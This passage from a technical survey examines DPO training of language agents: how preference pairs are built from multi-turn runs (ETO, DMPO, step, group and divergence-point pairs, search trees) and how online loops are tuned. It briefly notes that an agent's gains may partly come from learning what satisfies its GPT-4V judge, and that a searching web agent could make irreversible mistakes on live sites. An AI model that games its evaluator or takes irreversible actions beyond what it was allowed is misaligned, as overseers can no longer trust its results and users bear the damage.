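Much of the improvement comes from making the model reliably give the answer that already won a vote among its attempts. Before training, Wang and colleagues recorded which MATH500 problems the initial model would solve by such a vote. After training, the Llama model solved about 90% of these, and a mathematics version of Qwen2.5-1.5B solved nearly all of them. Both also solved some problems that the initial vote had missed. A user who can run 32 attempts per question could thus get much of the benefit by voting, without training.

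The collapse on AIME 2025 matches the theory's prediction for $\alpha$ close to 1. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B got fewer than 1% of its attempts right, so nearly every pseudo-label was wrong. During training, the average vote share rose towards 100% while accuracy fell to zero. A developer without the correct answers would have seen only the rising agreement, which looks the same when training is going well.

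## Turning runs into preference pairs

An agent's run mixes text the policy wrote with text from the environment, and two runs at the same task seldom have the same length. DPO's loss needs one log-probability gain for each member of a pair, so a developer has to decide which tokens to count and whether to compare whole runs or only parts of them.

### Which tokens count

The full probability of a run has two kinds of factor: the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability $P$ for each observation. Let $h_j$ be everything the agent has seen before action $a_j$. The run's log-probability gain over the reference model is then

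$$\sum_j \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_j \mid h_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_j \mid h_j)} + \sum_j \log \frac{P(o_j \mid h_j, a_j)}{P(o_j \mid h_j, a_j)}$$

The second sum is zero because training changes the policy but not the simulated house. Masking the observations therefore gives the exact gain that the DPO derivation requires.

Without the mask, the second sum would include the probabilities the language model assigns to the simulator's text, and those do change during training. Part of each update would lower the probability of the observations in failed runs, which has nothing to do with choosing better actions. That part could be large, since observations are often much longer than actions. In *Davinci-Tool*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built preference data for a tool-using agent, and in that data a decision of about 70 tokens follows an average context of 3,340. The masked tokens stay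 in the context because the next action depends on them.

The definition of an action varies. In *Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024), a web agent's action includes all the tokens in its thought, browser command and explanation, plus those in its plan at the first step. The agent's history contains only its past actions and the current web page, leaving out earlier pages, whose code can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

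The agent should have the same context in training as in use. In *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, Tang (2026) first trained a customer-service agent on pairs with a plain system prompt, then deployed it with a prompt that added planning advice. Its average reward fell from 0.349 to 0.296.

### What differing lengths do

The gain is a sum over tokens, so a longer run affects the margin more. Suppose the successful lettuce run takes 10 actions and the failed one takes 30 because the agent wandered. Each action has 30 tokens. With $\beta = 0.1$, raising the log-probability of every token in the successful run by 0.01 adds 0.3 to the margin. Lowering every token in the failed run by the same amount adds 0.9. Three quarters of the change comes from making a run less likely that may consist largely of repeated commands.

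In *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) measured how the length of rejected runs affects DPO in ScienceWorld, a text simulator of school science experiments. They sorted the rejected runs into three groups by length, with equal numbers of pairs in each. The longer the rejected runs were, the worse the agent trained with DPO performed.

Comparing runs step by step also requires placeholders to fill the gaps in the shorter run. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization*, found that such placeholders add noise to the training of phone agents. Giving more weight to the steps that mattered for a user's privacy preferences raised a compliance score from 31.9 to 38.9, and also ignoring positions where the chosen run had only a placeholder raised it to 46.2.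 People collected and checked these runs, so the method isn't label-free. Adding up each run separately avoids placeholders but leaves the imbalance between long and short runs.

### A correction for many turns

Shi and colleagues also object to the derivation. If the KL penalty applies to each action separately, the best policy has a different normalising constant for every state. Two runs that pass through different states then have different constants, which don't obviously cancel. Their alternative, direct multi-turn preference optimisation (DMPO), applies the penalty to the state-action occupancy measure, which describes how often a policy reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$ there. For a run of $T$ actions, with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that gives later steps less weight, it is

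$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = \frac{p_0 + \gamma\, p_1 + \cdots + \gamma^{T-1} p_{T-1}}{1 + \gamma + \cdots + \gamma^{T-1}}$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the policy is in state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$ there.

The best distribution now has a single constant $Z$ for all states, and the reward for a step is

$$r(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{d^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)} + \beta \log Z$$

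Adding up a run's discounted rewards multiplies $\beta \log Z$ by $(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$. This factor depends on the run's length $T$, so the $\beta \log Z$ terms of a short run and a long run still don't cancel. Shi and colleagues divide each run's total by this factor so that the terms cancel.

The probability of reaching step $t$ depends on every action up to that point. An early action's gain therefore appears in many terms of the sum and a late action's in few. Collecting the terms gives the margin

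$$m = \beta\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T_c-1} \phi(t,T_c)\, g_t^{c} - \sum_{t=0}^{T_r-1} \phi(t,T_r)\, g_t^{r}\right], \qquad \phi(t,T) = \frac{\gamma^t - \gamma^T}{1-\gamma^T}$$

where $g_t^c$ and $g_t^r$ are the log-probability gains of the action at step $t$ in the chosen and rejected runs, and $T_c$ and $T_r$ are the runs' lengths. The only practical difference from DPO is the weight $\phi$, which is 1 for the first action and falls from there.

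| | Weight of 1st action (of 10) | Weight of 5th | Weight of 10th | Total weight, 10 actions | Total weight, 30 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 30 |
| DMPO, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 1 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 5.4 | 14.7 |
| DMPO, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 1 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 4.6 | 8.7 |
| DMPO, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 1 | 0.06 | 0.001 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A small $\gamma$ removes the advantage of long runs, but it also gives later actions almost no weight in the loss. In the lettuce task, the agent has to find the lettuce before it can forget the fridge, so the decisive mistake comes late and would hardly count. On WebShop, Shi and colleagues got the best results from a small $\gamma$ when the rejected runs were noisy and from a larger one when they were clean.

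DMPO's theory is less well supported than its weights. Plain DPO is already sound in a deterministic text game, according to Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues' token-by-token derivation, because each intermediate state's constant appears twice along a run with opposite signs and cancels out. *SDPO* (2025), a paper on training social agents with segments of dialogue, argues that DMPO misapplies the Bradley-Terry model and never justifies its length normalisation. Shi and colleagues themselves concede that there may be no policy that can reach the ideal distribution, and call their loss a good approximation.

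In Shi and colleagues' experiments on multi-turn agents with noisy rejected runs, DMPO beat DPO in eight of ten comparisons across two models and three simulators, but only by 0.5 to 2.5 points out of 100. The largest difference favoured DPO. On familiar ALFWorld tasks, Llama-2-7B scored 47.4 with DPO and 43.3 with DMPO. Cleaning the data helped more. Removing rejected runs with repeated actions or meaningless words raised the DMPO agent's score by 3.5 points on WebShop and 10.5 on familiar ScienceWorld tasks. A program can detect repeated commands without labels, so this improvement takes little effort.

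*LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) applies DMPO to agents that work in a computer terminal, pairing a higher-scoring run with a lower-scoring one from the same environment.

### Whole runs: the ETO method

Other methods change what goes into a pair instead of reweighting it. The main options differ in what they need from the environment.

| What to pair | Where both outputs start | What enters the loss | Extra work |
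|---|---|---|---|
| Whole runs | The instruction | Every action | None, given two finished runs |
| Single steps | The same state | One action from each | Returning to the state and finishing a run from each action |
| Groups of actions | The same state | A few consecutive actions from each | Dividing runs into groups, with several continuations per group |
| Divergence points | A matching point in two finished runs | One action from each | Finding the match |

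The standard example of whole-run pairs is exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO), which Song and colleagues introduced in 2024. Their agent, Llama-2-7B-Chat, first imitated expert runs. It then learned from pairs that each compared one of its own attempts with the expert's, with the higher-reward run as the chosen one. Song and colleagues dropped pairs with equal rewards and trained on the rest for three passes, using the imitation-trained agent as the reference model.

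Some of the expert runs were machine-generated. For WebShop, Song and colleagues started with a few human runs and added GPT-4 runs that earned a reward above 0.7. These runs may be imperfect, so the agent's own attempt is sometimes the preferred one in the pair. For ScienceWorld, a search algorithm produced the expert actions and GPT-4 wrote the reasoning for them.

The table compares ETO with imitation alone and with rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which adds the agent's own successful runs to the expert data and trains the agent to imitate both. The figures are average rewards out of 100.

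| Test tasks | Imitation | RFT | ETO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 63.1 | 63.6 | 67.4 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar | 67.4 | 71.6 | 73.8 |
| ScienceWorld, new | 53.0 | 54.3 | 65.0 |
| ALFWorld, familiar | 60.0 | 62.9 | 68.6 |
| ALFWorld, new | 67.2 | 66.4 | 72.4 |

ETO's largest gain over imitation was on new ScienceWorld tasks, such as boiling lead after training on boiling water. On WebShop, which gives partial credit, the share of fully correct purchases rose from 33.0% to 37.5%.

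Later experiments confirm that ETO helps, though not everywhere. Shi and colleagues reran it with the same model and scored 69.8 on WebShop. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, tested it with two newer models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. It scored four to eight points higher than imitation on ALFWorld, but on WebShop it gained only 1.2 points with the 7B model and nothing with the 1.5B model.

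On WebShop and ScienceWorld, the first two rounds of this cycle improved the agent, but further rounds eventually made it worse. On ALFWorld, only the first round helped, and after the second the agent was worse than after imitation alone. Song and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, since every round uses the same tasks and the same expert runs. They also suspect that ALFWorld's all-or-nothing reward contributed.

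The pairs may be part of the problem, because in nearly all of them the expert wrote the chosen run and the agent wrote the rejected one. The policy can therefore lower the loss by imitating the expert's style. Jung, Padhi and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Co-Evolving Agents* that the agent's own failures are often too poor to give a useful contrast, and that DPO mostly raises the probability of a small set of expert runs.

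Jung and colleagues' remedy is a second agent trained to fail narrowly. They train it with DPO on pairs of failed runs, with the higher-scoring run as the chosen one, so it learns to produce near-successes. These become the rejected runs for the main agent. They also add a small imitation loss on successful chosen runs, to keep DPO from lowering the probability of rejected runs while doing too little to raise that of chosen ones. The method needs an environment that gives partial credit. In ALFWorld, every failure scores 0, so near-successes can't be distinguished from other failures by score.

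### Why ETO's step pairs failed

Training on a pair of whole runs also lowers the probability of the good actions in the failed run, so Song and colleagues tried pairs of single actions too. They replayed the expert's run up to step $t-1$ and let the agent act from step $t$ to the end. They then paired the agent's action at step $t$ with the expert's, using the final rewards to decide which was preferred.

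| Pairs on WebShop | Learning rate | $\beta$ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | – | – | 63.1 |
| Whole runs | $10^{-6}$ | 0.1 | 67.4 |
| Single steps | $10^{-6}$ | 0.1 | 8.3 |
| Single steps | $10^{-7}$ | 0.5 | 62.8 |
| Both kinds | $10^{-6}$ | 0.1 | 64.3 |

The agent's performance collapsed almost completely when it was trained on step pairs with the settings that had worked for whole runs. A tenfold lower learning rate and a higher $\beta$ prevented the collapse, but the agent still did no better than with imitation.

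Song and colleagues suspect that the final reward is a poor measure of one action's quality. Their procedure makes it an especially poor one, because it judges the expert's action by how the expert's continuation ends and the agent's action by how the agent's ends. If the agent fails 40% of the time even from a good position, about 40% of its correct actions enter the data as rejected. In a whole-run pair, the loss at least pushes down the later mistake too.

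Better estimates make step pairs workable. Gao and colleagues tested IPR, an earlier method that scores a step by finishing the task several times from that point. With Qwen2.5-7B, IPR averaged 63.8 over three benchmarks, compared with 63.5 for ETO and 60.9 for imitation. Its loss covers everything from the decision point to the end of the run, so it also takes an action's consequences into account.

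### Restoring the same state

If the environment can return to a saved state, the agent can try several actions from it and finish the task from each. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues built their environments with this in mind. Language models wrote the environments, the tasks and the programs that check the results. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues first trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on 30,395 successful runs that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had generated, then used the trained model to make preference pairs:

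1. The agent completes a task, always taking its most likely output. Before each decision, a program saves the state of the environment.
2. The program keeps up to ten of these decision points. At each one the agent samples two alternatives to its original decision.
3. For each alternative, the program restores the saved state and executes the decision. The agent then finishes the task, again taking its most likely output at every step.
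4. A checker marks each run as a success only if it meets every requirement of the task.
5. Where one decision led to success and another to failure, the two form a pair, with at most one pair per decision point.

All ten decision points share the original run, so a task needs at most $1 + 10 \times 2 = 21$ runs. The procedure produced 1,150 pairs. Only the differing decisions enter the loss, so the two members of a pair are almost equal in length, averaging 68 tokens for chosen decisions and 70 for rejected ones.

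Because the same policy finishes every run, a good action is no longer penalised because its continuation was worse than an expert's. But the label still depends on how well the agent can follow up, so a good first action counts as a failure if this agent would mishandle the rest of the run. Each decision also gets only one continuation, so a single later mistake can determine the label.

| Benchmark (multi-turn tool use) | Before training | After imitation | After DPO |
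|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 52.4 | 85.1 | 88.2 |
| BFCL v4 multi-turn | 30.4 | 60.6 | 62.8 |
| MCP-Atlas | 16.9 | 52.8 | 56.2 |

Imitation accounts for most of the improvement. The DPO gain on MCP-Atlas is three of 89 tasks, so it could easily be chance. The gain on τ²-bench came entirely from its retail tasks, where the score rose from 73.7 to 79.8. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues didn't train on whole-run pairs like ETO's for comparison, so their experiment shows that their own pairs can help a strong agent but not that they work better than ETO's.

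### Search trees

A search tree can give each action more than one continuation. In Agent Q, every web page the agent reaches is a node, and the policy proposes several actions there. To choose which action $a$ to explore from page $h$, Putta and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from game-playing programs. It picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q(h,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{1 + N(h')}}$$

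Here $Q$ is the average reward of the runs that took this action, $N$ is the number of visits, and $h'$ is the page that follows. The second term favours actions the search has rarely tried. Each run continues to the end, and its reward of 0 or 1 updates the averages at every node it passed through. If three of four runs succeed after one action and one of four after another, their $Q$ values are 0.75 and 0.25.

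These averages are rough because each node has few runs, so Putta and colleagues also have the untrained model rank the proposed actions by how useful they look. Each action's value is a weighted average of its ranking and its search result. Two actions become a pair if their values differ by more than a threshold.

A theorem in the same paper supports pairing actions by value. If the probability of preferring one action to another is $\sigma$ of the difference in their values, DPO's best policy multiplies each action's reference probability by $e^{Q/\beta}$, as reinforcement learning would. Agent Q meets this condition only roughly, because it estimates the values and then treats the higher-valued action as certain to be preferred in every pair above the threshold.

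In WebShop, whole-run DPO raised the success rate from 28.6% to 40.6% (a figure caption in the paper gives 37.5%), and search-based pairs added only 0.9 points. Search-based pairs made more difference on the live OpenTable site, where a restaurant booking takes about 14 steps, twice as many as a WebShop purchase.

| Training on OpenTable (Llama 3 70B) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.6% |
| Fine-tuning on 600 successful runs | 67.2% |
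| Then DPO on whole runs | 71.8% |
| Then DPO on search pairs, outcomes only | 75.2% |
| Then DPO on search pairs, outcomes and the model's ranking | 81.7% |

The last three rows all start from the fine-tuned model. Letting the best agent search while carrying out the task raised its success rate further, to 95.4%. GPT-4V judged whether a booking was complete, apparently in both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from learning what satisfies it. Still, the pattern fits the idea that finding the decisive action gets harder as runs get longer.

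Search requires the agent to return to earlier states. In a text game, it can restart and replay the same commands, but on a live website it can't undo a payment or a sent email. Putta and colleagues acknowledge that their agent could make many irreversible mistakes while searching, and that this limits where it can safely run.

### Groups of actions

Some actions achieve little on their own. To cool the lettuce, for example, the agent has to walk to the fridge, open it and use it. Gao and colleagues' hierarchical preference learning (HPL) therefore uses pairs of short action sequences as well as pairs of whole runs and pairs of single steps.

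They divide each expert run into groups of actions by applying a fixed rule, splitting where the policy is unsure what to do next, or asking GPT-4o to mark the subtasks. From the start of each group, the reference policy samples a rejected group with the same number of actions, which removes most of the length problem. They estimate a group's value by having the policy finish the task five times from the group's end and averaging the rewards. Training starts with pairs of short groups whose values differ clearly, then adds pairs that are longer or closer in value.

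With Qwen2.5-7B, the best version of HPL averaged 67.3 over three benchmarks, compared with 63.5 for ETO. On new ALFWorld tasks, it scored 84.1 against ETO's 77.9. HPL uses all three kinds of pairs at once, so these results don't directly compare groups with whole runs. However, removing the group pairs hurt performance more than removing either of the other kinds. Training without the set order lowered the average from 67.8 to 65.3 in a separate test.

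Gao and colleagues also offer a proof that groups reduce the variance of the loss at little cost in bias. It requires groups of at least

$$k = \log_\gamma \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon}{2\beta R_{\max}}$$

actions, where $\epsilon$ is the bias one will accept and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. They say that their benchmarks, which give a reward only at the end, correspond to a $\gamma$ close to 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.1$ and a maximum reward of 1, that means 528 actions, while an expert run in ALFWorld takes about ten. The proof therefore says nothing about groups of three, and the case for them rests on the experiments.

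HPL also depends on expert runs, which GPT-4o supplied, and collects all its data before training. An online version would have to use the agent's own successful runs instead of the expert's.

### The point where two runs diverge

Step pairs can also come from finished runs. Tang's system takes a successful and a failed run at the same task and pairs the two actions taken at the point where the runs diverge. The agent, Qwen3.5-9B, handles simulated customer-service conversations in τ²-bench. A planning aid called ToolGraph suggests which tool to use next, based on the tools' inputs and on 532 earlier successful runs.

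The program first searches the successful run for a moment that resembles the agent's situation in the failed run but where the agent took a different action. The two situations must concern the same customer or booking and the same pending goal, and share at least 40% of the known facts. If the program finds no such moment, it compares the runs message by message from the start until they differ.

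This matching takes little compute but is imprecise. The pair uses the successful run's context for both actions, so the rejected action appears in a conversation where the agent never took it. That action may have been sensible given what the agent had observed in its own run. Even when the contexts match exactly, the first difference may not have caused the failure. In the lettuce task, two runs may diverge because the agent opens a cupboard first in one of them, long before it skips the fridge in the failed run.

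Tang checked for this with τ²-bench's record of which actions are correct. A filter dropped candidate pairs if the successful run contained an error before the split, or if the rejected action was correct. It removed 57% of the candidates in retail, 26% in airline, 14% in telecom and 12% in banking. An agent without such a record would have kept all those pairs. Because the filter relies on this record, the method isn't strictly label-free.

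After filtering, 161 pairs remained. ToolGraph alone raised the average reward over 375 tasks from 0.304 to 0.338, and adding DPO raised it to 0.355. The training runs came from these same tasks, and Tang chose the final model from 16 candidates partly by its score on them, so some of the 0.017 gain from DPO may be luck. The reward on telecom tasks hardly changed. About half of the telecom runs used up their 50 steps looking up phone lines before they changed anything, and comparing actions at a split gives no direct signal about when to stop looking.

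The 16 candidates provided a useful warning sign. For each one, Tang recorded the average log-probability gain of the chosen actions, the margin, and the share of pairs the model ranked correctly.

| Model | Gain of chosen actions | Margin | Pairs ranked correctly | Result on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps, $\beta = 0.20$ | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | Best of the 16 |
| 150 steps, $\beta = 0.20$ | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | Banking reward fell to 0.01 |
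| 150 steps, $\beta = 0.15$, higher learning rate | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | Airline and retail collapsed |

The model with the largest margin and the best ranking was the worst agent of the three. A negative gain means the chosen actions became less likely during training, and the margin grew only because the likelihood of the rejected actions fell further. Tang found the sign of this gain a better guide to agent performance than the margin or the ranking. Computing the gain requires no new runs. The evidence comes from one model on one benchmark.

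### Starting from a weak policy

Song and colleagues also ran ETO without any expert runs. They had the untrained Llama model attempt WebShop tasks several times, then used DPO to train it on pairs of its own runs that had earned different rewards.

| Training on WebShop, no expert runs | Average reward |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| DPO on self-made pairs | 12.5 |
| Fine-tuning on its own successes | 48.4 |
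| The same fine-tuning, then DPO | 51.2 |

DPO alone made the agent worse. The model made a fully correct purchase in only 7.5% of its test runs, so in many pairs the chosen run was probably just the less bad of two bad purchases. DPO also controls only how likely the chosen run is relative to the rejected one. When it makes a failed run less likely, that probability moves to other runs, and for a weak policy most of those also fail. Fine-tuning on successes avoids both problems because it raises the probability of runs that worked.

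Other agents also gained more from imitation than from DPO. Fine-tuning on successful runs raised the OpenTable agent's success rate from 18.6% to 67.2%, and whole-run DPO then added 4.6 points. On τ²-bench, imitation raised the Davinci-Tool agent's score by 32.7 points, and DPO added another 3.1. DPO seems to work best as a second stage, once the policy often succeeds and its failures are similar enough to its successes for the comparison to be informative.

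The first stage needs some successes to imitate. Song and colleagues chose WebShop for this experiment because the untrained model already earned fairly high rewards there, while in ALFWorld it completed no tasks. Putta and colleagues had the same problem on OpenTable. Their first model, already trained for agent work, made no successful bookings, so they replaced it with Llama 3 70B.

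## Running the loop: refresh schedule, settings and choice of checkpoint

Once a source of verdicts and a way to build pairs are in place, online training repeats the same few steps hundreds or thousands of times. Each update changes the outputs that later updates learn from, so a setting that does little harm in one offline pass can ruin a long online run.

### One pass of the loop

1. Sample. The policy attempts every task in a batch several times. Lanchantin and colleagues sample from the policy's probabilities unaltered, so the pairs contain the mistakes it actually makes. More attempts make it likelier that a task produces both a success and a failure, but for an agent each attempt is a complete run.
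2. Judge. With pass-or-fail verdicts, they pair a random correct answer with a random incorrect one. With scores, they pair the highest with the lowest, a rule they chose for its simplicity and stability.
3. Drop ties, where all attempts got the same verdict. In their mathematics data this removes roughly half the problems in a batch.
4. Update the policy with the DPO loss. Using every combination of correct and incorrect answers, instead of one random pair, made no substantial difference.
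5. Refresh the generator by copying the new weights to the model that writes the outputs, every $s$ updates. A small $s$ keeps the pairs current, while a large one lets generation and training run in parallel.
6. Refresh the reference model, or leave it alone. A fixed reference limits the total drift from the starting model. A moving one limits only the drift since the last refresh.

### How often to refresh the generator

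Lanchantin and colleagues varied $s$ for one starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics, they drew on about 260,000 problems, and a program compared each final answer with a reference answer. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over 50 attempts per problem.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
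| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Refreshing the generator raised Math500 scores by about four to five points, but how often it was refreshed made no clear difference, given standard errors of a little over one point. Those errors only measure variation between sampled answers, so repeating the training could shift the scores further.

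For chat they used 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT, and a reward model scored the answers. Two GPT-4 models then judged the results on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and ArenaHard. (The paper's own table prints its column headings in the wrong order. The order below follows the error formats and a later table in the same paper.)

| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | ArenaHard, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | ArenaHard, GPT-4o |
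|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Again, the large improvement comes from moving from offline training to anything fresher. An interval of 10 lowered the ArenaHard score by about seven points under one judge and made almost no difference elsewhere.

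Improvement on one kind of task didn't carry over to the other. Online DPO on chat alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on chat and maths together raised it to 57.3, and the AlpacaEval score with GPT-4o as judge reached 65.6, slightly higher than with chat training alone.

All of this is single-turn. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that semi-online training would suit agents, because the policy could keep learning while long runs finish, but they didn't test it on agents.

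### Why online DPO and GRPO scored alike

In the online mathematics runs, the reference model moved with the generator at every update, so every pair started with a margin of zero and a gradient weight of one half. The DPO gradient reduces to

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\frac{\beta}{2}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\right]$$

In a GRPO group of two answers, one right and one wrong, the weights are 0.5 and −0.5. Apart from GRPO's small KL term, this gives the same gradient without the factor $\beta$, so it is not surprising that the two methods ended within a point of each other. The GRPO runs used groups of eight, which did better than groups of four (58.1 against 55.7 on Math500) and no worse than groups of twelve.

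The formula also shows that $\beta$ no longer holds the policy near a fixed model here. It only scales the gradient, much as a learning rate does.

### Whether to refresh the reference model

Many online loops refresh the reference policy. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard algorithm, in which each round's reference is the policy from the end of the last round. *Humanline* (2025) loads the policy and the reference from the same checkpoint at the start of each round. *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also refreshes the reference in the middle of a round if the log-probability gains of the two outputs in any pair differ by more than a set limit.

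Using the latest policy as the reference for each round weakens the restraint on drift from the original model. A round trained to convergence multiplies each output's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. After $n$ such rounds, each starting from the last policy, the factor is $e^{nr/\beta}$, the same as for a single round with $\beta/n$. Ten rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ are therefore equivalent to one round at 0.01. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) adds that a policy trained on bad verdicts passes on its errors when it becomes the next reference.

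In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analyse a reference that blends the log-probabilities of the current policy, with weight $\alpha$, and a fixed model, with weight $1-\alpha$. For DPO with consistent rewards, the total effect of repeated rounds settles at $1/(1-\alpha)$ times the effect of one round. This is a factor of ten at $\alpha = 0.9$, and at $\alpha = 1$ the effect grows without limit. If the verdicts form a cycle, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a loop that uses only the current policy as its reference may never settle. They prove that the loop converges if the reference stays close enough to the fixed model and the updates are mild enough. They checked these results by simulating the equations on preferences among four answers, without training a language model.

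Lanchantin and colleagues' experience with mathematics points the other way. With a fixed reference, online runs were more likely to break down.

### What broke, and how well the causes are known

The settings differed a good deal between the two tasks, which makes some of the failures hard to attribute.

| Setting for online DPO | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Learning rate | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
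| Adam $\epsilon$ | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-8}$ |
| Gradient clipping | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Reference model | Moves with the generator | Fixed |
| Batch size | 64 | 32 |

In the mathematics runs with a fixed reference model, answers sometimes shrank until they were too short to be useful, and the validation reward fell with them. Faster training increased the risk. Lanchantin and colleagues compared runs with and without refreshing the reference model, which gives direct evidence linking the problem to the fixed reference. They hypothesise that the policy could earn reward by moving to very short answers, because answer lengths had two peaks, one very short and one very long, and short answers were more often correct at the start.

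That doesn't explain why refreshing the reference helps, but the loss function may. The current model gives its own answers a higher log-probability than an old reference does, on average, because the average difference is the KL divergence. The difference also tends to be larger for long answers. Suppose it averages 0.05 per token, and one answer has 200 tokens and the other 1,000. At $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is −4 if the short answer is chosen and +4 if the long one is. The gradient weights are 0.98 and 0.02, so pairs in which the short answer is chosen dominate the update. Refreshing the reference sets both weights to 0.5. At $\beta = 0.01$, the value in the chat runs, they would be 0.60 and 0.40 even with a fixed reference. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, but it would matter for agents, whose runs vary even more in length.

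On chat, answers grew longer instead, because the reward model tends to score longer answers higher. Lanchantin and colleagues did not change the loss, but corrected for length when they chose a checkpoint.

DPO runs also diverged suddenly, and raising $\epsilon$ in the Adam optimiser made this rarer. Adam divides the running average of each weight's gradient by the gradient's typical size plus $\epsilon$. For a steady gradient of $10^{-6}$, an $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$ gives a step of 99% of the learning rate, and an $\epsilon$ of $10^{-4}$ gives 1%. For a gradient of $10^{-2}$, both values give at least 99%. The larger $\epsilon$ therefore slows learning but suppresses steps that are mostly noise. Lanchantin and colleagues offer this suppression as a possible reason why divergence became rarer, but they publish no controlled comparison of $\epsilon$ values. When the reference moves at every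 update, a smaller $\beta$ shrinks every gradient, so a large $\epsilon$ may then stop the policy from learning much.

They found an interval of 100 updates too unstable on chat, though it gave the best Math500 score. On mathematics, 100 updates cover 6,400 problems, about 2% of the collection. On chat, they cover 3,200 prompts, so the policy trains on each of the 1,000 prompts about three times before the generator changes. This repetition may have caused the instability, but the fixed reference, the smaller $\beta$ and the optimiser settings could also have contributed, and no experiment tested these factors separately. Setting the interval by the number of passes over the tasks is probably safer than copying an update count from another project.

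Lanchantin and colleagues found entropy collapse in every semi-online and online mathematics run, with both DPO and GRPO. The policy's probability became much less evenly spread over possible next tokens, while answer length stayed stable. They found no fall in entropy with offline DPO, but they measured it on answers from the old generator, which couldn't have revealed one. Chat runs lost less entropy. The researchers suggest this may be because a reward model gives graded scores, but they didn't run a test that changes only the type of reward.

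Adding a bonus for entropy to the loss, at four strengths from 0.0001 to 0.0005, didn't reliably keep it stable. A collapsed policy also leaves the loop with less data to train on, because near-identical attempts get the same verdict and step 3 discards them.

### Sampling the two members of a pair

Kim and colleagues analyse a DPO step in a simplified setting where outputs don't affect one another. They find that an output becomes more likely if it wins more of its comparisons than the policy's current margins predict. An output gets a direct correction only if it appears in a pair, so sampling new pairs from the current policy puts the corrections on outputs the policy is likely to produce.

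Drawing both members from the policy may still not be the fastest way to learn. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, track an error, the difference between two outputs' true reward gap and the margin the policy assigns them. One DPO step corrects the error on a pair in proportion to the slope of the logistic function, and that slope is lower for wide reward gaps. To even out the corrections, they sample each pair in proportion to

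$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(z)} = 2 + e^{z} + e^{-z}$$

where $z$ is the reward gap. The constant 2 corresponds to drawing both outputs uniformly. The exponential terms correspond to drawing one output with a preference for high reward and the other with a preference for low reward. A suitable learning rate then cancels the main part of the error in a single step, and only a part proportional to its square remains.

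With rewards between 0 and 1, the error after $T$ updates is at most $0.588^T$ for uniform sampling and $0.5^{2^T-1}$ for the mixture. After five updates, these bounds are about 0.07 and less than one billionth, respectively. True rewards are unavailable in practice, so Shi, Zhou and Du also analyse a version that uses the policy's implicit rewards, for which the bound is $0.611^{2^T-1}$.

These rates assume exact gradients and a separate parameter for every output, and neither assumption holds for a language model. With noisy gradients, the proof shows only that the error falls to a level determined by the noise.

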